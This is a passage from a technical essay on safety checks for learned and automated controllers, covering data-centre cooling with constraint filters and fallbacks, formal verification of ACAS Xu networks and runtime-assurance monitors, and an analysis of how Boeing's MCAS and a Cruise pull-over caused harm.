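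*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes two versions of a learned cooling system. The first, used from 2016, recommended settings, which operators vetted and applied by hand. The operators learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the load across more machines, but found that following its advice took too much effort. The 2018 version applies the settings itself, while operators supervise and can take over at any time.

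The software made a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, which was too many for anyone to review carefully, so Google relied on automatic checks. It also confined the software to a narrow operating range, even though this reduced the energy savings.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller technical account. With the building-controls company Trane, the team adapted what they call a similar algorithm to a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's own system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. However, the checks examine commands the same way whatever method produced them.

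### One control cycle

In Luo and colleagues' system, each cycle starts with 50 sensor measurements. The software generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, including chiller temperatures, pump flows and the number of cooling towers in use. It leaves out any combination that breaks one of 59 constraints on the settings. It can enforce these constraints with certainty because checking them requires no prediction.

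Ten neural networks then predict each combination's energy use and 24 other quantities, such as the highest water temperature over the next 15 minutes. The networks share a design and training data but start from different random weights, so the spread of their predictions gives a rough measure of uncertainty. For an upper limit, a combination survives only if

average prediction + standard deviation ≤ limit

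Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F (7.2°C). A combination with an average prediction of 44.2°F and a standard deviation of 0.5°F passes because the sum, 44.7°F, is within the limit. If the standard deviation were 1.2°F, the combination would fail because the sum would be 45.4°F.

The software usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for uncertainty. In 5 per cent of cycles, it instead favours uncertain combinations to gather data, but these must also pass the constraint checks.

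The local control system then checks the command against its own rules before applying it. In Google's data centres, this second check limits the effect of a fault in the cloud software or the connection, much as the F-15's flight computers limited commands from the separate computer that ran its networks.

At Luo and colleagues' sites, control returned to Trane's hand-written rules if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if no combination passed the checks. Either company could also switch off the learned controller, and Trane then had to re-enable it manually. Google's system transfers control gradually to avoid sudden changes.

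### Errors that pass both checks

A power-grid shield uses a model of the grid, but the cooling controller's predictions come from networks trained on the plant's own records, which can contain little information about the effects of different settings. Trane's rules had made many of the same choices throughout the historical data, so Luo and colleagues' early networks often predicted from the plant's state alone, regardless of the proposed settings. Ten networks with this fault could agree closely and still be wrong, in which case the uncertainty check would miss their errors.

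Luo and colleagues caught the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the model's predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers instead of one should use more energy when the building needs little cooling. The combined score from these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues found the same weakness in records from a Google server floor. They trained one model on a week of ordinary operation and another on three hours of deliberate random variation. Under comparable conditions, control based on the three-hour model cost 6.5 per cent less than control based on the week-long one. Recordings made in shadow mode, with the ordinary controller in charge, could be uninformative for the same reason.

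Small error rates also matter more when the search covers many combinations. If 10,000 of 100,000 combinations would overheat the water and the filter catches 99.9 per cent of those, ten unsafe ones remain. They may well rank near the top, because too little cooling often saves energy. The local check might not catch them either, if each setting is acceptable by itself.

A faulty sensor can make both checks pass when they should fail. At one site, the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, where the water temperature limit was 45°F. The learned controller learned that setting the chiller to 47°F still gave a reading of 45°F in the pipe. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for poor calibration, which it is if the pipe sensor is accurate. If that sensor reads 2°F too low, the water is at 47°F, and every check that relies on the sensor still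 passes.

The team had to correct the constraints repeatedly. Facility managers had never had to write down all their limits, and a second check cannot enforce a limit that was never written down. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action. In other cases, Trane's rule-based controller took actions that the constraints prohibited for the learned controller, so the team relaxed the constraints.

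### How much time slow heating allows

Suppose a cooling loop holds 100 tonnes of water and removes 5 MW of heat. Warming that water by 1°C takes about 419 MJ. If a bad command cuts cooling by 10 per cent, the water warms by 1°C in about 14 minutes. If the water can safely warm by 2°C, the controller has about 28 minutes to correct the mistake. By comparison, an F-16 sinking at 100 m/s loses 50 m of altitude if its backup controller acts half a second late.

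If cooling stops completely, the same 2°C margin lasts less than three minutes, and the next scheduled decision could come too late. The narrow operating range therefore matters as much as the slow heating, because it keeps the effect of a bad command closer to slow heating than to a complete loss of cooling. Doubling the heat load without adding water would halve the time available in both cases. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that researchers have often validated learned cooling on air-cooled sites rather than on liquid-cooled supercomputers, so their results may not carry over.

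Conditions on a server floor can change faster than those in a large water loop. Lazic and colleagues' software adjusted fan speeds and water valves every 30 seconds, with limits on both the range of each command and its change per step. These limits also applied during the three hours when the software varied its commands randomly and did not yet have a useful model.

The ordinary controller is a strong fallback because it ran the same plant before the learned one did. It does not have to bring the plant to a stop or, like the F-15's conventional controller after a real failure, handle damaged equipment. But some decisions are slow to undo. In Luo and colleagues' system, chillers could turn on and off at most once every two hours, to avoid wear, so before shutting one down the controller had to check that the others could provide enough cooling for that long. The networks predicted only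 15 minutes ahead, and the team used hand-written rules for this decision.

### Later deployments

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned controller that ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The operator at first let it control only four of the 10 or 11 cooling units in each room, then six, then all. The remaining units stayed under conventional control, so a complete failure of the learned controller in the first stage would have left most of each room's cooling untouched.

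This controller has weaker checks than Google's. Its training score penalises high temperatures, but in the deployment that Zhan and colleagues describe, the software sends commands straight to the cooling units with no separate check. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that first training a network to imitate an existing controller, and then correcting the commands it proposes, reduced temperature violations far more than penalties did.

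Zhan and colleagues' software also smooths its commands by averaging the latest five outputs. Because the outputs are five minutes apart, only a fifth of a sudden change takes effect at once, and the full change takes 20 minutes. This delays harmful commands and urgent increases in cooling equally.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that tests candidate controllers in a digital twin, a simulation that live sensor data keeps up to date, before human experts verify them. The paper cites industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI-based decisions fell from 76 per cent in 2022 to 58 per cent in 2024, and describes learned control in production data centres as still at an early stage. Commercial interest continues, and Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports a joint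 trial of software that predicts server temperatures and adjusts the cooling.

### Savings and their baselines

| Source | Reported saving | Compared with | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao | 12%, rising to about 30% | The sites' performance before AI control | Energy per unit of cooling over time |
| Luo and colleagues | 9% and 13% | Trane's rules, tuned before the test | Alternating days for three months, matched by weather and load |
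| Zhan and colleagues | 14–21% | A conventional controller on each cooling unit | Periods with similar server loads |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 4.09% | Conventional control | Case studies on a real cooling system |

These percentages measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. Google compared its results with past performance, so its figure could partly reflect weather or new equipment. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that an earlier claim of a 40 per cent saving from the recommendation system drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

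Luo and colleagues' comparison is the most convincing. The two controllers ran on alternate days, so conditions were similar for both, and the researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects did not count towards the other's results. But the tests ran only in the milder months between summer and winter, and the savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load.

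The largest saving Zhan and colleagues report comes from comparing 24 hours in November with seven and a half hours in May. In a better test, each controller ran for 14 days on four units, and the learned one used less cooling energy at every server load. The percentage savings apply only to the cooling units in the room. In the room with the 21 per cent saving, those units' energy use fell from about 4.3 to 3.4 per cent of the servers' energy use.

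### Missing violations and fallbacks

The safety results are much less detailed. Gamble and Gao say that Google's system operates safely but do not report how many violations, rejected commands or returns to ordinary control occurred. Without those figures, an outsider cannot tell whether the checks were rarely needed or often prevented trouble.

Luo and colleagues report that their controller satisfied the temperature and flow constraints about as often as Trane's rule-based controller, which also violated them at times. This comparison is useful because it provides a baseline for safety as well as energy. But the learned controller's violations could still have been larger or lasted longer. If the researchers also discarded the two hours after an emergency handover, the figures would omit what happened after the most serious failures.

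The alternating days tested the return to ordinary control dozens of times at each site. Those handovers were planned, but an emergency handover might start with the water already too warm or a chiller switched off. Because temperatures rise slowly, engineers could test an emergency handover by injecting a fault on a cool day with spare chillers running.

Zhan and colleagues report no temperature violations in their 2,000 hours. If violations occur at random at a constant rate, the true rate could still be as high as one every 670 hours, or about 13 a year, at 95 per cent confidence. In many of those hours, the learned controller ran only some of the units. On a small test rig with a stricter temperature limit, their controller again had no violations, while two other learned controllers used less energy but overheated the air supplied to the servers.

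### Guidance on AI in operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partners including the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. It covers the use of AI in operational technology, meaning computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including building management systems. The American Hospital Association (2025) says the guidance can inform hospitals' use of AI in energy control, heating and ventilation.

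The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. A strict reading would favour Google's 2016 arrangement, which its operators found too laborious. But the agencies also suggest safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors as points where a person can intervene, and a supervised system like the 2018 one could provide those. An independent sensor would also help with the miscalibrated water pipe.

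The agencies' guidance on fallback is close to what Google and Luo et al. built. The agencies advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, include AI failures in their safety procedures and test new systems away from production equipment first. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run a plant manually.

Cloud control fits less easily with the security advice from CISA and its partners. They prefer systems that send data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access to that network, whereas Google's cloud software has to send commands back every five minutes. Zhan and colleagues avoided the cloud connection by running their controller on a server inside the data centre, but this does not add the missing check on the controller's commands.

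In their guidance, the agencies also ask operators to log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of staff and other machines. Such logs could supply the missing counts of rejected commands and fallbacks, but the agencies do not ask operators to publish them.

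## Aircraft collision avoidance: checking the network and its supervisor by computer

Luo and colleagues tested their cooling networks by changing one setting at a time, which covers only the cases engineers think to try. A verifier is a program that can check every input in a range at once. Researchers developed many verifiers by working on ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

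ACAS Xu works much like an override layer. It issues one of five advisories every second. "Clear of conflict" leaves the aircraft on its course, as a correction of zero would. The other four override the course with a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) reports that the designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a large table, which neural networks then reproduced in about a thousandth of the space.

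The early prototype had 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft are at the same height. Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. An engineer can look up any entry in a table, but a network may give unexpected advice for inputs that fall between its training examples.

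### What Reluplex proved

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of these networks over whole ranges of inputs. Each network has 300 ReLUs, units that pass a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once a program fixes which ReLUs are on, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Some earlier tools could handle only 10 to 20 units in a single layer.

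Reluplex proves a property by searching for a counterexample, such as an input where the other aircraft is far away and the network still advises a turn. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. It lets some ReLUs hold inconsistent values and repairs them as it searches. It tries a ReLU's on and off cases separately only when the repairs do not resolve the inconsistency. If it exhausts the search without finding a counterexample, the property holds.

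Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" when it is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs leave the advisory unchanged. Proving such properties is an NP-complete problem, so the worst-case running time probably grows exponentially with network size. The method is still in use, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies it to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

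### Twenty-five advisories in a row

Each of these properties concerns a single advisory. ACAS Xu starts to act when the aircraft are 60,760 feet apart. If they fly straight at each other at the system's top speed of 1,200 feet per second each, they meet after 25 seconds, so even the fastest encounter involves about 25 advisories.

One of the original properties requires a turn whenever the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A network that alternated between left and right turns every second would satisfy this property, but the aircraft would barely leave its initial course.

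Bak and Tran therefore checked the closed loop, working backwards from near collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. They divided these states into small regions. For each region and each advisory, they calculated every state that could have led there one second earlier, then ran the networks and discarded the states where they would not have given that advisory. They repeated the calculation from the remaining states. A region is safe if no earlier states remain, and unsafe if a path leads back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter could begin.

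To keep the number of network runs finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. When the rounded system proved unsafe, they refined the grid until they found encounters in which the networks also allowed a collision without rounding.

Bak and Tran assumed that the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed, that the sensors were perfect and that the aircraft receiving advisories obeyed them instantly. A failure under such easy conditions is strong evidence against the prototype, since a real system would have to cope with them and with much worse. A proof of safety under them would be weaker evidence in the prototype's favor. Bak and Tran did prove a rounded version safe for a restricted range of speeds, but their analysis checked for collisions only once a second. At a closing speed of 2,400 feet per second, an aircraft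 can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so the analysis could miss a collision between checks. They note that slightly enlarging the sets of states would cover the time in between.

### Bounding a network with two units

Many newer verifiers calculate bounds on a network's output instead of searching its on-off patterns. A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is

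r = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The output is zero for negative x, rises with x and levels off at 0.5. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that it never exceeds 0.6.

The quickest method tracks the range of each unit separately. The first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so r is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is too loose because it combines values that cannot occur together. The first unit reaches 1 only at x = 1, where the second is 0.5.

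Bound propagation keeps the link to x by enclosing each unit between straight lines. Over this range, the first unit never rises above 0.5x + 0.5, and the second never falls below 0.5(x − 0.5). Subtracting gives

r ≤ (0.5x + 0.5) − 0.5(x − 0.5) = 0.75

This is better but still above 0.6. The slack comes from the first unit, which bends at x = 0 while its upper line is straight.

Branching removes the slack by splitting the range at zero. For negative x, both units are off and r is exactly 0. For positive x, the first unit equals x and the second is at least x − 0.5, so r is at most 0.5. Both halves satisfy the requirement, which completes the proof.

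| Method | Lower bound on r | Upper bound on r |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges | −0.5 | 1 |
| Straight lines | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Straight lines, range split at zero | 0 | 0.5 |
| True range | 0 | 0.5 |

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN applies these steps to control problems. It first looks for a counterexample by adjusting inputs in the direction that worsens the result. If it finds none, it calculates bounds once over the whole input range, then splits the range wherever the bounds are inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The verifier returns "verified", "falsified" or, when time runs out, "unknown".

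The number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of state variables. Cutting each variable's range into ten gives 100 pieces for two variables and a trillion for twelve. The quadrotor that no tool in Akinwande and colleagues' comparison could certify has twelve. α,β-CROWN avoids much of this work by splitting the variable that most affects the bound and dropping each piece once it is certified.

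### Why reachable sets swell

To follow a closed loop through time, a verifier starts with a box of possible states and calculates a box that contains every state the system could reach one step later. The next step starts from that box, so any unreachable states in it are carried forward too.

Take the one-dimensional machine from the discussion of SCPO, with x its distance from the target:

x⁺ = x + u, with u = −0.5x

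If x starts between −1 and 1, the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that bounds x and u separately must also allow for x = 1 with u = 0.5, a combination that never occurs, so its bounds on the next state widen to ±1.5. After ten steps, the bounds reach ±58, although the machine is within 0.001 of its target.

Linear bounds on u in terms of x avoid this error, but they leave some slack wherever the machine's equations are nonlinear or a ReLU switches inside the box. A machine that tends to magnify small differences also magnifies this slack.

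Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, simulated a vehicle steering past two obstacles. With a simple linear controller, every sampled path missed the obstacles, but the boxes calculated to bound the vehicle's possible positions overlapped an obstacle, so safety was not proved. With a neural controller whose training score included box size, the boxes stayed clear for all 24 steps. In another test, two controllers drove almost identically, but the one trained with more weight on small boxes had much tighter bounds.

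Designers can therefore reduce the verifier's slack through training. Li and colleagues report a similar benefit for a two-dimensional quadrotor, where verification was five times faster for a controller trained on the verifier's bounds than for one trained on counterexamples.

Mitsch says in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that slack limits reachable-set guarantees to no more than a few seconds in practice, which is of little use for a flight of several hours. The calculation can sometimes avoid this limit by finding a box that the vehicle can't leave. In one of Chaudhury and colleagues' examples, the box for step 23 lay entirely inside the box for step 22, so the simulated vehicle was guaranteed to stay in the step-22 box forever once it had entered. But that box was about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, around a goal only 1 unit square.

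### Sensors and filters inside the loop

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that most closed-loop verification assumes the controller reads the machine's state directly. A controller that uses a camera is harder to check because a slight change of angle can alter every pixel. Allowing every pixel to vary independently would make the bounds too loose to be useful. Estornell and colleagues instead calculate how each object in the image moves or turns as the state changes, and pass the resulting pixel bounds through the controller. Someone must first divide the scene into objects, which is easier for a simulated pendulum than for a street.

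Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the controller's estimate as the true state plus a bounded error, then look for the worst possible error at each moment. Their method calculates the set of states from which a failure is possible within a fixed time. This can give tighter results than carrying boxes of possible states forward in time, but Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025) write in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* that methods of this type scale poorly with the size of the system.

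Ajeyemi and colleagues study a control loop containing a safety filter. The filter solves optimisation problems repeatedly, so calculating the loop's reachable set takes a lot of computation. They train a network to imitate the filter, calculate the reachable set with the network in its place, then enlarge the set to account for the difference between the network and the filter. If the network imitates the filter badly, the enlarged set can be too large to be useful.

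### Checking a clipped correction

Clipping a correction is enough to prove its output limit. For the one-dimensional machine, it is also enough to prove that once x is within ±1, the closed loop keeps it there, whatever the network computes. The base controller brings any such x within ±0.5, and a correction clipped to ±0.5 can then move it no further than ±1.

A stricter requirement makes the network's behaviour matter. Suppose the machine must stay within ±0.6 and the correction is the two-unit network. If the layer adds the network's output, then

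x⁺ = 0.5x + r

and a machine that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.15, 0.225, 0.34, 0.51 and 0.75. It breaks the requirement on the fifth step and goes on towards 1. If the layer subtracts the output instead, every starting state within ±0.6 leads to a state between −0.3 and 0. The correction never exceeds 0.5 in either case, so a proof of the output limit cannot tell the safe version from the unsafe one.

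Splitting the range at zero is enough for linear bounds to prove that the closed loop is safe in the safe version. Simulating a single run shows that the other version is unsafe.

For a real machine, engineers can give α,β-CROWN the base controller, the correction network, the clip and the machine's equations as one formula. The verifier can then check a Lyapunov condition like SCPO's over whole boxes of states instead of only at grid points, apart from a small tolerance at the target.

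α,β-CROWN accepts only box-shaped ranges, but the edge of a safe set is usually curved. Li and colleagues therefore surround the set with a box and check that every state in the box is either outside the set or leads to a next state that is still in the box and has a sufficiently lower Lyapunov value. They add disturbances, such as gusts, as extra inputs with their own ranges.

The certificate applies to one set of weights. A layer that keeps learning in service would need a new check after every update, and a result of "unknown" would have to count as a refusal. The ±1 guarantee would not need rechecking, because it depends only on the clip, the base controller and the machine.

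### Proofs about the supervisor

Engineers can also prove that the supervisor works and leave the network unverified. They usually do this with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof that people help to construct. The proof can use symbols for speeds and distances, so it can cover many machines for an unlimited time. Engineers model the system as a hybrid program, which combines the discrete steps of software with continuous physical motion.

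Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) applied this approach to ACAS X in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. They proved which arrangements of two aircraft make an advisory safe under stated assumptions. They then compared the result with the version of ACAS X in development at the time and found cases where its advice conflicted with the proof. Engineers can use such a proof as an independent standard for judging a table or a network.

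NASA researchers have proved a general rule for Simplex systems. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, reduce the safety of the whole system to three statements:

1. The system starts in a safe state where either the monitor's condition or a separate handover condition holds.
2. Whatever the untrusted controller does between two checks, the system stays safe, and if the monitor's condition fails, the handover condition holds.
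3. From any state that meets the handover condition, the backup keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The untrusted controller can be a black box, but the second statement requires a limit on what it can do between checks, such as the maximum acceleration in Slagel and colleagues' braking example. Clipping a correction can provide such a limit if engineers also know the range of the base controller's commands.

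Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, apply the rule to a drone that meets another head-on, as might happen on a delivery route between tall buildings. The backup keeps the drone's forward speed and accelerates it sideways. The untrusted controller may continue only while the gap between the drones satisfies

gap > D + 2V · (τ + √(2D/A))

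where D is the required separation, V the top speed of each drone, τ the longest time between checks and A the sideways acceleration.

Suppose D is 50 m, V is 20 m/s and A is 4 m/s². Moving 50 m sideways takes √(2 · 50/4) = 5 seconds, during which the drones close by 200 m. With a check every second, they can close by another 40 m before the monitor reacts. The backup must therefore take over at a gap of 50 + 200 + 40 = 290 m. Checking every tenth of a second would reduce this to 254 m.

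The proof also requires τ to be shorter than the 5 seconds that the sideways move takes. Slagel and colleagues say working through the braking proof was crucial to discovering a limit of this kind. Ordinary testing could miss such a limit if the test computer always ran its checks quickly.

### A monitor that fitted the simulator

Software derived from a proof can still be unsuitable for the machine it controls. In Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues' *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, researchers wanted to replace the path-following controller of an MRZR, an off-road vehicle that the US Army had equipped to drive itself, with a neural network. The existing controller was slow and did not always follow complicated paths accurately.

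The network steers towards a series of waypoints, each with a required position, heading and maximum speed. Kopylov and colleagues call a state safe if the vehicle can still reach the next waypoint within a set margin. They proved that a safe action always leads to another safe state, and that every safe state offers a safe action until the vehicle arrives. A tool called ModelPlex then turned the proof into a monitor, a short list of inequalities that a computer can check almost instantly. If the network's command fails the check, the vehicle uses a safe alternative.

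The proof took several person-months. With ordinary coordinates, the formulas were so large that simplification software ran on them for hours. The researchers made progress when they described the vehicle by two points, the centres of its tightest left and right turns.

In a simple simulation, the first network reached more than 99 per cent of feasible waypoints, and the monitor also worked. But the real vehicle responded less quickly and accurately than the simulated one. Kopylov and colleagues retrained the network in a more realistic simulation, and the Army's evaluators reported that it followed paths more closely than the old controller, although it sometimes accelerated too hard. The monitor was still based on the simple vehicle model, in which steering responds instantly, so it was "not yet applicable to the real vehicle".

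In one of the paper's examples, the position margin is about a third of a metre, but if the steering takes half a second to respond, a vehicle moving at 5 m/s travels 2.5 m before it starts to turn. The second theorem also guarantees only that some action is safe for some length of time, which may be shorter than the real controller's update period.

The planner also sometimes chose waypoints that the vehicle could not safely reach, and the proof does not cover those. The first definition of a feasible waypoint ruled out too many of the planner's choices, so the researchers had to relax it and prove the new version.

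### Combining the two kinds of proof

A theorem prover can prove that any command satisfying the monitor's inequalities keeps the machine safe indefinitely. Mitsch proposes using a network verifier to check whether the network's commands always satisfy those inequalities. The check concerns one output at a time, so the verifier does not have to build a reachable set and approximation error does not accumulate. In regions where the network fails this check, engineers can retrain it or rely on the monitor.

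For an override layer, the verifier would have to check the combined command of the base controller and the correction. The approach is attractive because it uses each tool for the task it suits. But the result is only as reliable as the vehicle model in the theorem prover, and the MRZR example shows how hard it is to prove anything about a realistic model.

### What the proofs assume

| Proof | Sensors | Timing | Physics | Software covered |
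|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, network properties | Not modelled | One advisory | None | The networks as mathematical functions |
| Bak and Tran, rounded ACAS Xu | Perfect | Advice every second, obeyed instantly | Ideal turns, constant speeds, other aircraft flies straight | The networks with rounded inputs |
| Li and colleagues, Lyapunov check | Perfect, unless engineers add errors as inputs | As modelled, in steps or continuous | The equations supplied | The controller as a formula |
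| Slagel and colleagues, head-on drones | Exact positions at each check | No check later than τ, backup acts at once | Other drone holds its line | A model of the switching logic |
| Kopylov and colleagues, path monitor | Exact position, heading and speed | Control can change at any instant | Point vehicle, instant steering, flat ground | The monitor's inequalities |

None of these proofs extends to the compiled program on board. A theorem prover works with exact numbers, but a computer rounds them, so the running program could accept a command that narrowly fails the monitor's inequality. A small margin can cover rounding. Guarding against programming errors requires other measures, such as tests or a compiler with its own correctness proof.

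Software delays can also violate a proof's timing assumption. If the monitor runs after 1.5 seconds instead of 1, the drones close by another 20 m. They are then 30 m apart along their route when the sideways move reaches 50 m, so they have already broken the separation rule. The formula is still correct, but the computer ran the check later than the proof assumed.

ModelPlex can also produce monitors that detect, during operation, when the machine's measured motion disagrees with the model. But the proof that the fallback is safe usually depends on the same model, so it may no longer apply when the monitor raises an alarm. Engineers would need either a fallback that tolerates the disagreement or a threshold that triggers the alarm while the model is still accurate enough for the fallback to work.

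## Two accidents: MCAS and the Cruise pull-over

Hand-written software can fail because of wrong assumptions about sensors and timing as easily as a learned controller can. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX contained no learned components. It could move part of the aircraft's tail without a pilot command, but only by a limited amount each time. Faulty sensor data activated it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed within about 13 minutes of take-off, killing 346 people.

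Fallbacks can also do harm. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road.

### What MCAS was for

Pulling back on an airliner's control column raises the nose by moving the elevator, a surface on the tail hinged to the larger horizontal stabiliser. The stabiliser also moves, and pilots trim the aircraft by adjusting it until they can hold the aircraft's attitude without steadily pushing or pulling on the column. A stabiliser that is far out of trim can overpower the elevator.

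The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), these engines made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in a few unusual conditions, such as the approach to a stall. MCAS restored the heavier feel by moving the stabiliser nose-down. It worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, so the pilot was the base controller and MCAS was the override layer.

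MCAS activated when the reading for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, rose above a threshold. It then moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full movement took about nine seconds. It moved the stabiliser less at high speeds, where the stabiliser has more effect.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor read too high because a repair had left it miscalibrated. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 *Final Committee Report*, written by its majority staff, quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the same false reading set off the stall warning and corrupted the airspeed and altitude displays. The pilots were supposed to notice and stop a faulty MCAS activation, but the same fault had corrupted the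 instruments they would use to diagnose it.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

The original MCAS worked only at high speeds. It required both a high g-force and a high angle of attack to activate, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near stalls at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum stabiliser movement to 2.5 degrees.

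The larger figure was used because a stabiliser has to move farther at low speed to have the same effect. But an out-of-trim aircraft can speed up, and aerodynamic forces grow roughly with the square of speed. A movement made at 250 knots therefore has about twice the effect if the aircraft then accelerates to 350 knots in a dive.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes a change from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". It also reports that Boeing had not updated some of its certification documents, including a preliminary safety assessment, to describe the low-speed version. Boeing told the House Transportation Committee that it had informed regulators of the change many times, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version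 operate in flight tests. Both accounts can be true, but a safety assessment of the 0.6-degree version is poor evidence about a version that can move the stabiliser four times as far.

### A limit on each movement but not on the total

MCAS reset when the angle of attack fell, and also whenever a pilot used the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the angle-of-attack sensor still read high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. Each command moved the stabiliser by a set increment, regardless of how far out of trim it already was.

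If m is the movement that MCAS commands in one activation and p the amount the pilot then reverses, the stabiliser's displacement after n activations is

displacement = (m₁ − p₁) + (m₂ − p₂) + … + (mₙ − pₙ), with each m ≤ 2.5°

The limit applied to each m separately. The software did not limit their sum, so the stabiliser could keep moving until it reached the end of its travel. The table shows the displacement if every activation is full-size and the pilot reverses the same amount each time.

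| Pilot reverses each time | After 1 activation | After 3 activations | After 5 activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 2.0° | 0.5° | 1.5° | 2.5° |
| 1.5° | 1° | 3° | 5° |
| 1.0° | 1.5° | 4.5° | 7.5° |

Five activations, with the five-second waits between them, take about 66 seconds plus the time the pilot spends trimming. If the pilot reverses 80 per cent of each movement, the aircraft is still out of trim by one full activation after the fifth.

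MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight, according to the House Transportation Committee. Twenty full-size movements would add up to 50 degrees, more than the stabiliser can travel, so the crew must have interrupted or reversed most of them. But if they had left half a degree uncorrected each time, the stabiliser would have ended up 10 degrees out of trim.

Because of the reset rule, each attempt by the pilots to correct the trim also set up another MCAS activation. With the sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser once and stopped if nobody had touched the trim switches. Testing MCAS alone would not reveal the repetition, because it came from the closed loop between the software and the pilot.

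In June 2016, a Boeing engineer asked whether a test pilot's trouble with repeated MCAS activations was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, except that pilots could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

NASA's F-15 had a fixed range limit to stop this kind of slow accumulation.

### What Boeing assumed about the pilots

The pilots could stop a movement with the trim switches, or disable MCAS by setting two cutout switches on the centre console. Boeing's safety case relied on them to do one or the other in time. In internal documents, Boeing gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds and recorded that a reaction slower than 10 seconds had been catastrophic in a simulator, because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from exceeding its speed limits. The House Transportation Committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to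 react in November 2012, and that Boeing never gave the result to the FAA, since no specific rule required it to.

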